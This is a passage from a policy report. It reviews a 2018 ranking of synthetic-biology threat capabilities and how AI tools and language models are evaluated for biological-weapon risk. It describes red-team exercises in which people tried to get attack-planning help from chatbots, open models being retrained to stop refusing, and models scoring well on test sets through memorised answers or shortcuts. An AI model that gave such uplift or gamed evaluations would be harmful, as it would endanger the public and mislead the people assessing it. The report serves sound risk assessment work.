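- They should evaluate the military and civilian systems that detect and report disease, and consider whether public health services need strengthening to recognise an unusual attack.
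- The government and scientists should consider ways to manage emerging risks better than lists of agents and controls on access can.

The committee preferred broad defences because nobody knows which approach an attacker will choose. Axios reported that at the briefing DiEuliis mentioned developing and stockpiling a universal flu vaccine as one possibility. Such a vaccine would also help in a natural outbreak, as would better disease monitoring, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. The Clade X organisers found that much of the public health response would be the same for an engineered outbreak as for a natural one.

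An engineered weapon might not cause a recognisable disease, which would make it harder for surveillance to detect. The committee therefore suggested better methods for detecting unusual symptoms and patterns of illness. It also suggested using computational tools for prevention, detection and attribution, and using synthetic biology to improve detection.

The recommendation about lists was the clearest break with existing regulation. Patrick Boyle, a committee member, told Axios that "you can't simply rely on list-based methods" to keep track of every agent that might matter. The committee did not propose abolishing the lists, because it thought that controls on physical materials, including synthetic DNA, had merit but would not stop every kind of attack.

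In every recommendation except the first, the committee asked agencies to "continue exploring", "evaluate" or "consider". This caution suited a study that could not assess the country's defences in full, but the wording makes it hard to tell whether agencies followed the advice, because even holding a meeting could count as doing so.

### Influence and agreement

The National Academies held closed briefings on the report for members of Congress and their staff. The best public evidence of the report's influence is Hassell's remark at the October 2018 workshop that the framework was informing the Defense Department's thinking. But he said this only four months after publication and did not identify a policy or budget that the department had changed.

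There is no clear public evidence that the framework became part of Defense Department policy. The department may use it in classified planning, so the lack of public evidence does not show that officials ignored the report. Ou and Guo, by contrast, claim too much for the report. They list three of the committee's recommendations and write that "these measures have been effective", without saying which measures the government adopted or what effect they had.

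It is easy to find people who agree with the committee. In 2020, Trump and colleagues complained that governments were "still imposing old rules on a new technology", and they criticised regulation that concentrates on pathogens. Their commentary is weak evidence that the military had taken up the report's ideas, even though several of them, including the lead author, worked for US Army research organisations. They built their case on other sources, and the Fink and Lemon-Relman reports had looked beyond lists of agents more than a decade earlier. Trump and colleagues also made different proposals from the committee's, asking institutions to treat security as an investment, involve social scientists early and coordinate internationally.

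The 2020 National Academies study *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* is also weak evidence of the 2018 report's influence, because the same institution often publishes several studies on related subjects. Showing that the 2018 report shaped the later study's conclusions would require finding one that depended on the earlier framework or ranking.

Congress mandated the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in 2022 to recommend ways of keeping the United States in a leading position in biotechnology, which is a broader purpose than the 2018 committee had. According to Chapman, Trolle and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic biology and genome engineering*, the commission's 2025 report called for stronger national and international standards to reduce both accidental and deliberate dangers, but its main recommendation was that the government prioritise and invest in biotechnology. The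 commission agreed with the 2018 committee that the risks need attention, but that point is too general to show that the 2018 report influenced it.

The commission also considered the benefits of biotechnology, which the 2018 committee had left out. Chapman and colleagues use golden rice, a crop engineered to improve nutrition, to explain why this matters for regulation. The crop has faced significant regulatory hurdles, which they attribute partly to an international agreement that emphasises assessing risks but not potential benefits.

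More recent policy has moved in a similar direction to the committee's advice but has not followed it closely. An executive order of May 2025 told federal agencies to review and update their biosafety and biosecurity policies. In July 2026 Chapman and colleagues reported that Congress was considering a Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would increase control over the content of DNA synthesis orders. The 2018 committee would probably have seen some value in this, since it thought controlling access to such materials had merit. But it also warned that these controls would not be enough, and under such a law the government would still need other ways to deal with attacks that do not depend on a suspicious order.

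## Has the ranking held up since 2018?

Nobody appears to have published a second ranking of the 12 capabilities, so anyone asking whether the first still holds has to piece the answer together from other work. Three later publications help most. In 2024, DiEuliis and colleagues tried out the framework on newer research. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is a technical assessment of AI tools trained on biological data. The Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026) describes four workshops, held in December 2024 and September 2025, on how to judge the risks and benefits of new biotechnology. The participants came from India, Peru, Mexico, Argentina and the United States.

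These works don't clearly overturn the 2018 ranking, but they cover only parts of it and are not independent of the original study. DiEuliis and Imperiale sat on the 2018 committee. Their co-author, Kavita Berger, works for the National Academies and often spoke at the workshops. Imperiale also co-chaired the 2025 committee (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). All three know the framework very well, but outsiders might have been quicker to find fault with it.

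### Microbes in the body

The clearest change concerns the microbiome. In 2018, limited understanding of it held back both making harmful substances inside the body and modifying the microbiome itself. To overcome this, researchers would have to learn more about how microbes establish themselves in people, exchange genes and interact with the body's processes.

DiEuliis and colleagues think research has since overcome several of these bottlenecks. Scientists have found that gut microbes strongly affect the immune and nervous systems. By 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved two microbiome treatments, both for digestive health, and many others were entering early trials.

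The three authors then considered the framework's factors. The growing variety of treatments raises concern because it could make the technology more usable. But the effects of most treatments last two weeks at best, and patients need high, consistent doses. The technology might therefore still make a poor weapon, because an attacker usually can't keep dosing a victim the way a doctor can keep dosing a willing patient.

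This is a good example of how to use the framework, and it also shows that the 2018 list of barriers was incomplete. The committee listed only a lack of knowledge. Six years later, that knowledge had improved, and the experts pointed to duration and dose as barriers instead. A planner who had watched only the listed barrier might have raised the alarm too early.

DiEuliis and colleagues did not give either capability a new level of concern. The two levels could change separately, because a harmful substance and a disturbed community of microbes do damage in different ways. The two-week limit is also not permanent. Companies that sell these treatments have a strong incentive to make them last longer, and the 2018 committee expected this kind of commercial demand to weaken barriers.

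### What AI tools can design

DiEuliis and colleagues also discussed AI, but mostly summarised other people's warnings and did not rate it on the four factors. They complained that computer scientists don't always have a say in such assessments. Their own paper gives some support to this complaint, because they mistakenly describe AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a large language model.

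The 2025 study, which a 2023 executive order had called for, went much further. The Defense Department paid for it, as it had for the 2018 study. The National Academies committee again used no classified information and said its report was not a threat assessment. The report left out general chatbots, so it doesn't show whether AI can make up for a beginner's lack of skill, which researchers have tested separately.

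The committee examined three harmful uses and assessed the capability that an AI tool adds to what people could already do. It called this added capability ∆AI. The last column of the table gives the closest capability in the 2018 ranking, though the match is approximate.

| Use of AI | What the committee found in March 2025 | Closest 2018 capability |
|---|---|---|
| Designing simple biological molecules, including toxins | Existing tools can do this, but the harm would probably be local | Manufacturing biochemicals (moderate to high, or moderate) |
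| Modifying a pathogen to make it more virulent | Tools may predict some specific features, but data are scarce and the biology is complex | Making existing bacteria (highest) or viruses (moderate to high) more dangerous |
| Designing a new virus | No available tool could do this, and no suitable training data were known to exist | Creating new pathogens (lower) |

These findings fit the 2018 committee's view that the work gets harder as the design moves further from anything in nature. The first row fits least well, because the 2018 categories cover making harmful substances, while the AI tools only design them.

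According to the National Academies, AI helps most in the design phase and does not necessarily make it easier to produce the result, a distinction that matters for everything in the table. A laboratory with excellent software may end up with more designs than it can build and test. The committee noted that making a single protein is much less of a bottleneck than making a virus, which helps people developing antibody treatments but also applies to toxins.

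The committee thought that better automated laboratories might make building and testing easier. Such laboratories are already in use, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes some where AI runs experiments with little or no human participation. But according to the report, someone still has to make and evaluate an AI-generated design before anyone can know whether it works.

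The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, gives a more alarming account in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*. It holds that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape" by speeding up work that used to require years of expertise and costly laboratories. Its account differs from the 2025 committee's partly because it includes chatbots, which the committee left out. The two also seem to disagree about laboratories, and there the committee's position looks stronger because software alone does not produce an organism. But the committee's findings on design are more than a year and a half old, which is a long time in AI, so they are not a reliable description of what the newest tools can do.

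### Which barriers have eased?

The table below goes through the four kinds of barrier from 2018, with knowledge divided further because the evidence is so uneven.

| Barrier | Evidence since 2018 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the microbiome | Research has closed several gaps | Eased, though other limits remain |
| Knowledge of how to alter pathogens | AI tools could predict some specific features by 2025 | Slightly eased |
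| Knowledge of how to design new pathogens | In 2025 no tool could design a virus | Still strong in 2025, unclear now |
| Knowledge of how to modify the immune system or genome | The three later works concentrate on other subjects | Unclear |
| Construction | Making an AI-designed organism was still a significant barrier in 2025 | Unclear for re-creating known bacteria |
| Production | Companies make more kinds of product, and newcomers need less knowledge and money | Probably eased for useful products, unclear for harmful ones |
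| Delivery | Little public evidence | Unclear |

"Unclear" appears often, for different reasons. Biologists could probably settle the question about bacteria from published research. Production is harder to judge because of trade secrets, and the evidence about delivery may be mostly classified.

The table leaves out human gene drives, which still depend on the slow pace of human reproduction.

If the committee repeated its exercise, modifying the microbiome would most likely be the capability to move up. Making harmful substances inside the body shares the same barrier but is already at the top, so it can't rise further. A relative ranking also doesn't measure changes in the overall danger. If all 12 capabilities became twice as easy, the danger would grow but the order would stay the same.

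### Have the defences improved?

The framework's fourth factor, potential for mitigation, can also change a capability's rank, and progress on it has been mixed. AI tools help defenders by saving time at the start of vaccine development. In early 2020, scientists took six weeks after the release of the new coronavirus's genetic sequence to publish the structure of the protein that vaccines target. The 2025 National Academies committee estimated that software could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours. Developers still have to test and manufacture the vaccine.

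The government has also tightened its rules on synthetic DNA. The Congressional Research Service reports that a White House policy of November 2026 requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy it from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the order. This should make it somewhat harder to misuse ordinary suppliers, but the rule doesn't cover attackers without federal funding. The 2025 committee had already called such screening an imperfect control, partly because new equipment could let people make DNA without ordering it from a company. Suppliers may also be unable to tell what an entirely new sequence designed with AI does.

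Progress has been slower in moving beyond lists of dangerous agents, as the 2018 committee asked the government to consider doing. In 2024 the government widened its screening guidance to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they come from an unregulated organism. The 2025 committee warned that identifying these sequences is difficult and depends heavily on context. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only federal biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the select agent programme, which still relies on a list.

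### Harms that the framework misses

DiEuliis and colleagues concluded that the framework "likely is sufficient" for new technology that affects conventional biological agents. They were less confident about anything else, and gave the example of biohybrid materials, which combine biological parts with substances such as metal or plastic. Researchers are working on concrete that uses microbes to repair itself, and have built a soft robot that moves using living muscle cells.

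The three authors judged the risk from such building materials to be low, because the work is at an early stage and demands a lot of skill, equipment and money. They also saw that a wealthy group might use the materials to put up buildings faster than it could with ordinary ones, or that a competitor might steal a company's designs. Neither misuse looks much like a biological attack. An analyst could record low concern on every question about casualties, outbreaks and medicines without ever considering the theft.

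This is a fair criticism of the framework's reach but not of the ranking, since the 2018 committee limited its study to attacks on people. The paper's positive conclusion also has thin support. Of its three case studies, only the microbiome resembles the problems the committee designed the framework for, and it is the only one where the factors led to a result that isn't obvious.

Participants in the workshop series had similar complaints about biosecurity rules in general. The organisers asked them to discuss large biological datasets in medicine, similar datasets in crop research, and DNA synthesis. The National Academies report that the planning committee reviewed existing guidance and found no single document that covered all aspects of these technologies. Uriel Alejandro López Lemus, who works in criminal investigation in Mexico, worried that criminals might use stolen genetic data to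 frame innocent people. That would be a serious misuse of biology that doesn't involve a pathogen or an outbreak.

The workshop proceedings record individual opinions rather than a judgement about what people can now build, and they mention the 2018 framework only in a short history of earlier policies. Some of the opinions support the sceptics of 2016. Shambhavi Naik of the Takshashila Institution in India pointed out that dangerous agents already exist in nature and need no engineering, so officials who restrict useful data may be "stopping a good thing" without stopping an attacker.

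Another complaint was that the rules often leave out benefits. Nidhi Adlakha of India's Regional Centre for Biotechnology said that none of the country's data security frameworks define how to assess benefits, and she wanted policies to require such assessments. DiEuliis and colleagues had written in 2024 that few if any frameworks weigh risks and benefits together. The 2025 committee heard that AlphaFold 3's developers had blocked its use for certain viral sequences, so expert vaccine researchers had to wait several weeks for access, a delay that a ranking of dangers does not measure.

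But benefits are also hard to rank. Naik thought they were usually more tangible than the risks but varied between cases and countries. Her example was gene editing for an inherited blood disorder, which would be truly useful in India only if it cost less than the existing treatment, a bone marrow transplant. The same therapy could therefore rank differently from country to country. Berger told the workshops that a few international frameworks for benefits exist, "and none of them are ever used".

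### Could the ranking be proved wrong?

No known attack has tested the ranking, and the absence of attacks is very weak evidence in its favour. Suppose an attempt with capability A would succeed 20% of the time and an attempt with capability B only 2% of the time. If nobody tries either, there will be no attacks, whichever is easier. If one group tries each, the chance of seeing no success is 80% for A and 98% for B, too small a difference to tell us much about which is easier. After ten attempts with each, the chances are about 11% and 82%, so the absence of successes would be informative. But the public doesn't know how many groups have tried.

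Successful prevention makes it even harder to tell whether the ranking has held up. María Espona, a co-chair of the workshop planning committee, said that when efforts to reduce biological threats succeed, "nothing happens", and that the people responsible cannot prove their work was the reason.

At the workshops recorded by the National Academies, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, an organisation that works on DNA synthesis screening, offered two other explanations for why misuse is rare. Few people want to do harm, and biology is difficult. She mentioned a Japanese cult that tried many times to develop a biological weapon, failed, and used a chemical one in 1995. The absence of attacks so far fits both explanations, but they have different implications for the effect of easier tools. Easier tools could change a great deal if the difficulty of biology is what protects people, but would change little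 if the protection comes from a lack of motive.

Even a successful attack using a capability from the lower level might not prove the ranking wrong. The committee could reply that it had left intent out of the ranking, and that a determined group had chosen a hard method and been lucky.

The claims about barriers are much easier to test, because legitimate laboratories face the same barriers. If researchers on harmless projects began to design very unusual organisms as reliably as they make small changes to existing ones, that would show, without an attack, that the committee was wrong about the difficulty of departing from nature. A second panel could also rate the capabilities from the 2018 evidence without knowing the original result. If its ranking were very different, that would show that the method depends too much on who is on the panel. A similar ranking would be reassuring but not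 conclusive, since two panels of biologists can make the same mistake.

In the microbiome case, when the listed barrier weakened, experts named other reasons the technology would make a poor weapon. They may well be right, but if experts can always find another barrier, no discovery will ever count against their original rating. Writing down beforehand which findings would raise or lower the level of concern would prevent this.

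### Who is watching?

The 2025 committee proposed something close to this, an "if-then" strategy. The framework's designers had used that phrase in 2017 for factors that matter only in combination, but the National Academies now used it for a series of warning signs. If a certain kind of dataset appears, agencies should look for a certain AI capability, and if that capability appears, they should look for particular outputs. For example, if scientists establish clear links between the genetic sequences of viruses and the severity of disease, agencies should test whether AI models can predict or design that severity. Crossing a threshold would trigger a new risk assessment, which the committee wanted to cover all four of the 2018 factors.

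The 2025 committee thus reused the framework mainly as a template for others. The committee itself mostly assessed the first factor, what the technology can do, and said that a full assessment of risk would combine its results with the framework.

Datasets are a sensible early warning sign because developers need them before they can train a model. AlphaFold depended on a public collection of protein structures that took laboratories decades to build. But a company could assemble a dataset privately, and the committee admitted that nobody knows how to calculate how much data a given capability requires. The strategy is also in some tension with another of the committee's recommendations, that the government fund large, public, AI-ready biological datasets. Both may be good advice, but the government would then produce some of the warning signs itself and would need to assess each dataset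 before releasing it.

Espona's proposal at the workshops was simpler. According to the National Academies, she wanted researchers to develop indicators of both risk and benefit and to collect baseline data as soon as possible. She did not propose specific thresholds. Her advice about baselines is still worth taking, because it is hard to show change without a starting measurement. The 2018 ranking has this weakness because the committee recorded what the barriers were but not how large they were.

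There is no clear public sign that any agency is responsible for repeating the ranking. The 2025 committee wanted the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute to develop the if-then strategy, but National Academies recommendations are not binding. The Center for Global Security Research's *Biosecurity 2026* (2026) summarises a workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory hosted in March 2026 to review the country's approach to biosecurity. DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, a military news story, mentions a coming update to the Defense Department's Biodefense Posture Review. Either effort could draw on the 2018 ranking, but revising it is not a stated purpose of either.

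Congress could direct the next official biodefense threat assessment to cover engineering biology, and the Congressional Research Service cites a Senate bill, S. 4363, as an example of how. That would give somebody a clear duty and a deadline, but it would not necessarily produce an updated version of the 2018 list, because a threat assessment normally considers intent. A capability might then rise or fall because of new intelligence about a group, even if the science had not changed. If the government classified the results, biologists outside it could not tell whether the science or the intelligence had changed the ranking.

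## How are AI systems assessed for biological danger?

Two kinds of AI system raise concern about biological weapons. Specialised biological models learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and predict or design biological molecules. General models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn mostly from text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot laboratory work.

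A specialised model might help a trained biologist design something new, while a general model might help a less skilled person do what experts can already do. Assessors therefore use different methods for each, and mostly sort specialised models by how much further study they deserve. Developers of general models set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are required, and test whether each new model has reached one.

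### Choosing which biological models to examine

There are too many specialised models to test them all. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) suggested a quick filter to the US government. It recommended scrutiny for three kinds of biological model:

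- models whose developers claim that they have a capability of concern;
- models trained on highly sensitive biological data;
- models trained with more computing power than a limit in the 2023 executive order on AI.

An official can apply these criteria without testing anything, but they are only indirect signs of danger. Developers may not know what their model can do, or may prefer not to say. The limit on computing power lost its legal force when the new administration revoked the order in January 2025, but it would have missed many tools anyway. Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, that developers can build many of them with modest computing resources and public data.

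Assessors can also choose what to test by starting from the harm. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) recommend assessing what a model enables people to do, whichever organism is involved. They cite the 2018 study as one of several National Academies reports that avoid lists of pathogens. They base their own categories on US policy on risky biological research and give examples of AI capabilities that correspond to each kind of experiment. At the time of writing, they considered only one of these examples fully realised and scientifically validated.

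Pannu and colleagues would first assess capabilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, or something similar in animals, plants or the environment. A toxin or a non-contagious disease can harm many people, but the damage is limited, whereas a contagious disease can keep spreading long after its release. They acknowledge that ordinary laboratory safety, by contrast, focuses more on common, less serious accidents.

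This priority would delay the assessment of a model that can design toxins but nothing contagious, even though the 2025 National Academies committee found toxins easier to design. An assessor with little time has to choose between a moderate danger that is already possible and a much larger one that may not yet be possible.

Turning a capability of concern into a test is also difficult. A language model can answer questions in English, but a model that works only with protein sequences needs a computational task. The developers of one large genomic model, for example, repurposed an existing performance benchmark for their safety evaluation. A good score doesn't prove that a design would work, and anyone who made a dangerous design to find out could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, in which a harmless task stands in for a dangerous one. A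 proxy is only informative if the two tasks are equally hard for the model. If scientists have published far more data about the harmless task, a model may do well on it and still fail at the dangerous one.

### RAND's index of biological tools

RAND, a US research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the most detailed ranking of specialised models so far. According to Zakaria, the researchers sorted tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogen properties. They chose 57 advanced tools from 24 countries, scored each on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined the results into one composite score. Most of the 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months.

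RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the top two groups. The last row of the table is the remainder.

| Group | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the researchers advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Take action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| All others | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Other writers often repeat one result from the index. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of these were fully open source, so anyone could obtain them. The second percentage is less precise than it looks because it represents eight of only 13 tools. Moving one open tool from Red to Amber would have lowered it to 58%, and moving one closed tool would have raised it to 67%.

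Availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be Red than a restricted tool with the same abilities. A high share of open tools in the Red group is therefore partly a result of the scoring method.

Chan and colleagues report no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If developers were consistently restricting their most dangerous tools, the more capable ones should be harder to get. Another survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguards.

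Openness matters so much because once other people have a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, its developer can no longer monitor what they do with it or withdraw their access. An assessment after release may still help officials strengthen other defences, but it is too late to influence who gets the model.

RAND plans to replace the one-off index with a continuously updated observatory. Software would search for new tools and a language model would read their technical descriptions, so that experts could concentrate on the tools that seem most worrying. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would see more detail. RAND also plans a calculator for developers to assess their own models, but says the result will not be a safety certificate.

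According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a RAND tool from February 2026 scores the severity of a biological modification and the technical ability an actor would need on separate scales. It also measures how much AI helps less skilled people. Separate scales make it easier to see whether the concern is that the harm would be great or that many people could cause it.

### Sorting uses of AI into tiers

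Chan and colleagues wanted to guide regulation, so they classified uses of AI instead of individual products. In September 2026 they sorted ten uses into tiers by misuse-relevant capability, accessibility and possible consequences.

| Tier | Uses of AI | General reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gene editing, modifying gene sequences, altering protein function, running automated experiments | Severe consequences, an ability to get past existing safeguards, or little human supervision |
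| Moderate to high | Predicting biological risks | Somebody could use a defensive tool to look for hazards |
| Moderate | Designing proteins, designing genetic circuits, screening drugs | Could contribute to harm, depending on the setting |
| Low | Analysing data, screening libraries of samples | Any danger is indirect |

Uses that weaken a safeguard or reduce human oversight tend to be in the top tier, so better defences could lower a rating even if AI kept improving. For example, if DNA suppliers learned to recognise a kind of disguised order, an AI tool that helped to disguise such orders would become less dangerous. A regulator who adopts the tiers should therefore review them when safeguards change as well as when new models come out.

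The tiers also depend on who is using the model and what other resources they have. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as moderate on its own but would raise the rating if the user could also get DNA made, worked inside a trusted institution, or could leave the work to an autonomous system. Accessibility is even harder to fit into the table because it varies by product. One protein design model may be free to download while another, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, is available only to selected researchers, so the table can give both the same starting rating but not a final one.

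Chan and colleagues call the tiers a heuristic rather than a validated scoring system. They give no rule for combining the three considerations, so two careful assessors could disagree about a tier. They rate gene editing as high because applying it to pathogens would have severe consequences, but some uses they rate lower would too.

The most practical part of the taxonomy may be another column in the original table, which shows where a safeguard would help most. For some uses the safeguard is screening DNA orders, and for automated experiments it is requiring a person to approve the work. A government can act on this advice even if it disagrees with the tier.

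Chan and colleagues also warn against treating biological design as a single ability. A model that predicts protein shapes well may still be unable to design a working protein, let alone a living organism. Progress has been fast, though. Researchers have used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. Other scientists found that such a model succeeded only with genomes close to known ones. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

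### When general models use biological tools

The two families are starting to merge because AI agents, general models that can plan a task and operate other software, can now run specialised biological models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, prioritises tools that help with design, engineering, optimisation and experimental planning, or with making further tools. It gives less attention to many defensive and analytic tools. Chan and colleagues show more concern about defensive tools, placing risk prediction in their second-highest tier.

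An agent matters most when a specialised model is powerful but hard to use. If only a few hundred experts can operate the model, only they can misuse it. An agent that operates it for other people partly removes that limit. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark in which every agent tested did better than the median expert on several computational design and automation tasks.

An agent and a biological tool could therefore each appear safe when tested separately but be dangerous together. Chan and colleagues recommend testing the complete system, including its access to software and laboratory equipment. This is sensible but would take a lot of work. Ten agents and RAND's 57 advanced tools would make 570 pairs to test, and each new version would add more. Assessors will probably have to start with the combinations that people already use.

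### Thresholds for general models

A general model can do so many things that it would be hard to give it a single place in a ranking. Developers instead decide in advance which abilities would require stronger protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this should work. The developer chooses a measurable sign of risk and the standard its safeguards must meet if a model shows that sign. If the safeguards can't meet the standard, the developer should pause development or deployment.

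A developer first has to choose which risks to track. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set five conditions for this choice. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either too sudden to respond to or impossible to reverse. OpenAI's list of tracked risks includes biological and chemical weapons. Requiring that a risk be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it might exclude a serious danger that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI has a separate category for research into such risks.

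The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two biological thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional severe harm.

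The two levels that OpenAI and Anthropic use address different risks. Help with known weapons would mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. Help with new weapons might benefit only a few capable groups, but those groups could do more harm because existing vaccines and tests might not work. A model could reach the first level and still be far from the second.

Anthropic and OpenAI have broadly similar safeguards at the lower threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update of October 2025, Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 requires stronger security against model theft and restrictions to prevent misuse for weapons. OpenAI's safeguards for a "High" model also include tighter security and protection against misuse.

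Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) considers three things together: the environment in which a model is used, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. For example, a model that is good at troubleshooting laboratory work may cause little concern if it is available only to a few hospitals whose use the developer monitors. The same ability would be more worrying in a model that a hostile group could download and run in private.

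The researchers use this analysis to define "red lines", which are intolerable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model could contribute to such an outcome. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a model in the red zone should not be developed or released further until the risk is lower.

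Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025 and found none in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone, and it said a firmer answer would need more detailed threat modelling. Some of the tests measured whether a model would refuse dangerous requests as well as what it knew. Thirteen of the 18 were open models, which users can retrain to stop refusing, so a good record of refusals is weak evidence of what these models could do for a determined attacker.

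### Recent threshold decisions

In 2025 the three large US developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their newest models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Anthropic activated its Level 3 protections in May. In July, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. Google DeepMind also released a model with additional safeguards.

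When a developer says that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it has decided to add safeguards until there is better evidence of safety, but it hasn't shown that the model has the capability. This policy is reasonable if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the possible harm, but it makes a list of "High" ratings poor evidence of how many models could help an attacker.

In September 2026 Anthropic found that CB-1 had been reached and CB-2 had not. The CB-2 finding is now the more important one, because a model that crossed that threshold could help with weapons that defenders have never faced. It is also harder to check. Researchers can give novices harmless tasks that resemble known laboratory work, but they cannot safely ask a skilled team to invent a new weapon with and without AI and compare the results. The finding therefore has to depend more on indirect tests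 and experts' judgement.

### Question sets and red teams

Developers and outside researchers use three main kinds of evidence. The easiest to gather comes from sets of questions about biology or laboratory problems, which they can put to every new model. Chan and colleagues report that on one well-known set, the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model in its original study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise.

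The model did about twice as well as the experts, but it still got more than half of the answers wrong. Anyone relying on it would need to recognise the wrong answers, which an expert could do much more easily than a beginner. A written test also doesn't measure whether somebody can carry out the advice.

Question sets can also mislead if similar questions were in a model's training data, because the model may remember the answers. Developers may train a model to do well on a particular test without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Chan and colleagues add that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple patterns, such as sequence length. A high score is therefore more convincing if the model still does well after researchers remove such shortcuts.

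Red-teaming resembles misuse more closely, because people deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model. Its value depends heavily on what that help is compared with. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exercise in which three groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The organisers concluded that the models could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group that used only the internet. The students might have found the same information with a search engine.

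Later studies compared people using the internet alone with people using the internet and a language model. RAND randomly assigned 45 people to one of these two conditions, and experts scored the plans they wrote. OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates. Neither study found a statistically significant improvement from adding the model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from an early 2024 model but did not publish full details of its method.

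Peppin and colleagues noticed that three of these four studies involved Gryphon Scientific, the firm whose method the 2018 committee had heard about. Gryphon knew the subject well, but if it made the same questionable assumption each time, similar results from the three studies would not be independent confirmation. All four studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are now useful mainly as examples of method.

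Developers often keep the details of their tests private to avoid helping attackers, but this leaves outsiders unable to judge whether a test was hard enough or the testers tried hard enough. Pannu and colleagues suggest that governments set up a secure way for companies to share their evaluations with each other and with officials.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most demanding evidence comes from controlled uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with AI than without it. The largest of these in a laboratory is Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they attempted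 five tasks that resembled parts of virology research.

In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. These percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person, so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence.

It also can't rule out that AI helped a good deal. So few people succeeded in either group that only a very large effect would have been detectable. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

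Hong and colleagues also analyzed the tasks individually and estimated that a novice with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without one. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. The estimate warrants some caution because they chose this analysis after seeing the results.

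A modest benefit on each task could matter if the tasks must be done in sequence. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each, which gives about a 1% chance of completing all five. If AI made success at each step 1.4 times as likely, the chance per step would be 56% and the chance of completing all five would be 5.5%, more than five times as high. At the lower end of the interval, the chance of completing all five would fall to about 0.2%. The trial doesn't show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

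The results are more trustworthy because the researchers registered the trial before it began and, later, registered their analysis plan before they knew which results came from which group. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. The forum represents companies that make these models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the funders did not control the trial's design or conduct.

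An attacker could find the work harder or easier than the trial's participants did. The participants had a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, and might already have some training. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university-level biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

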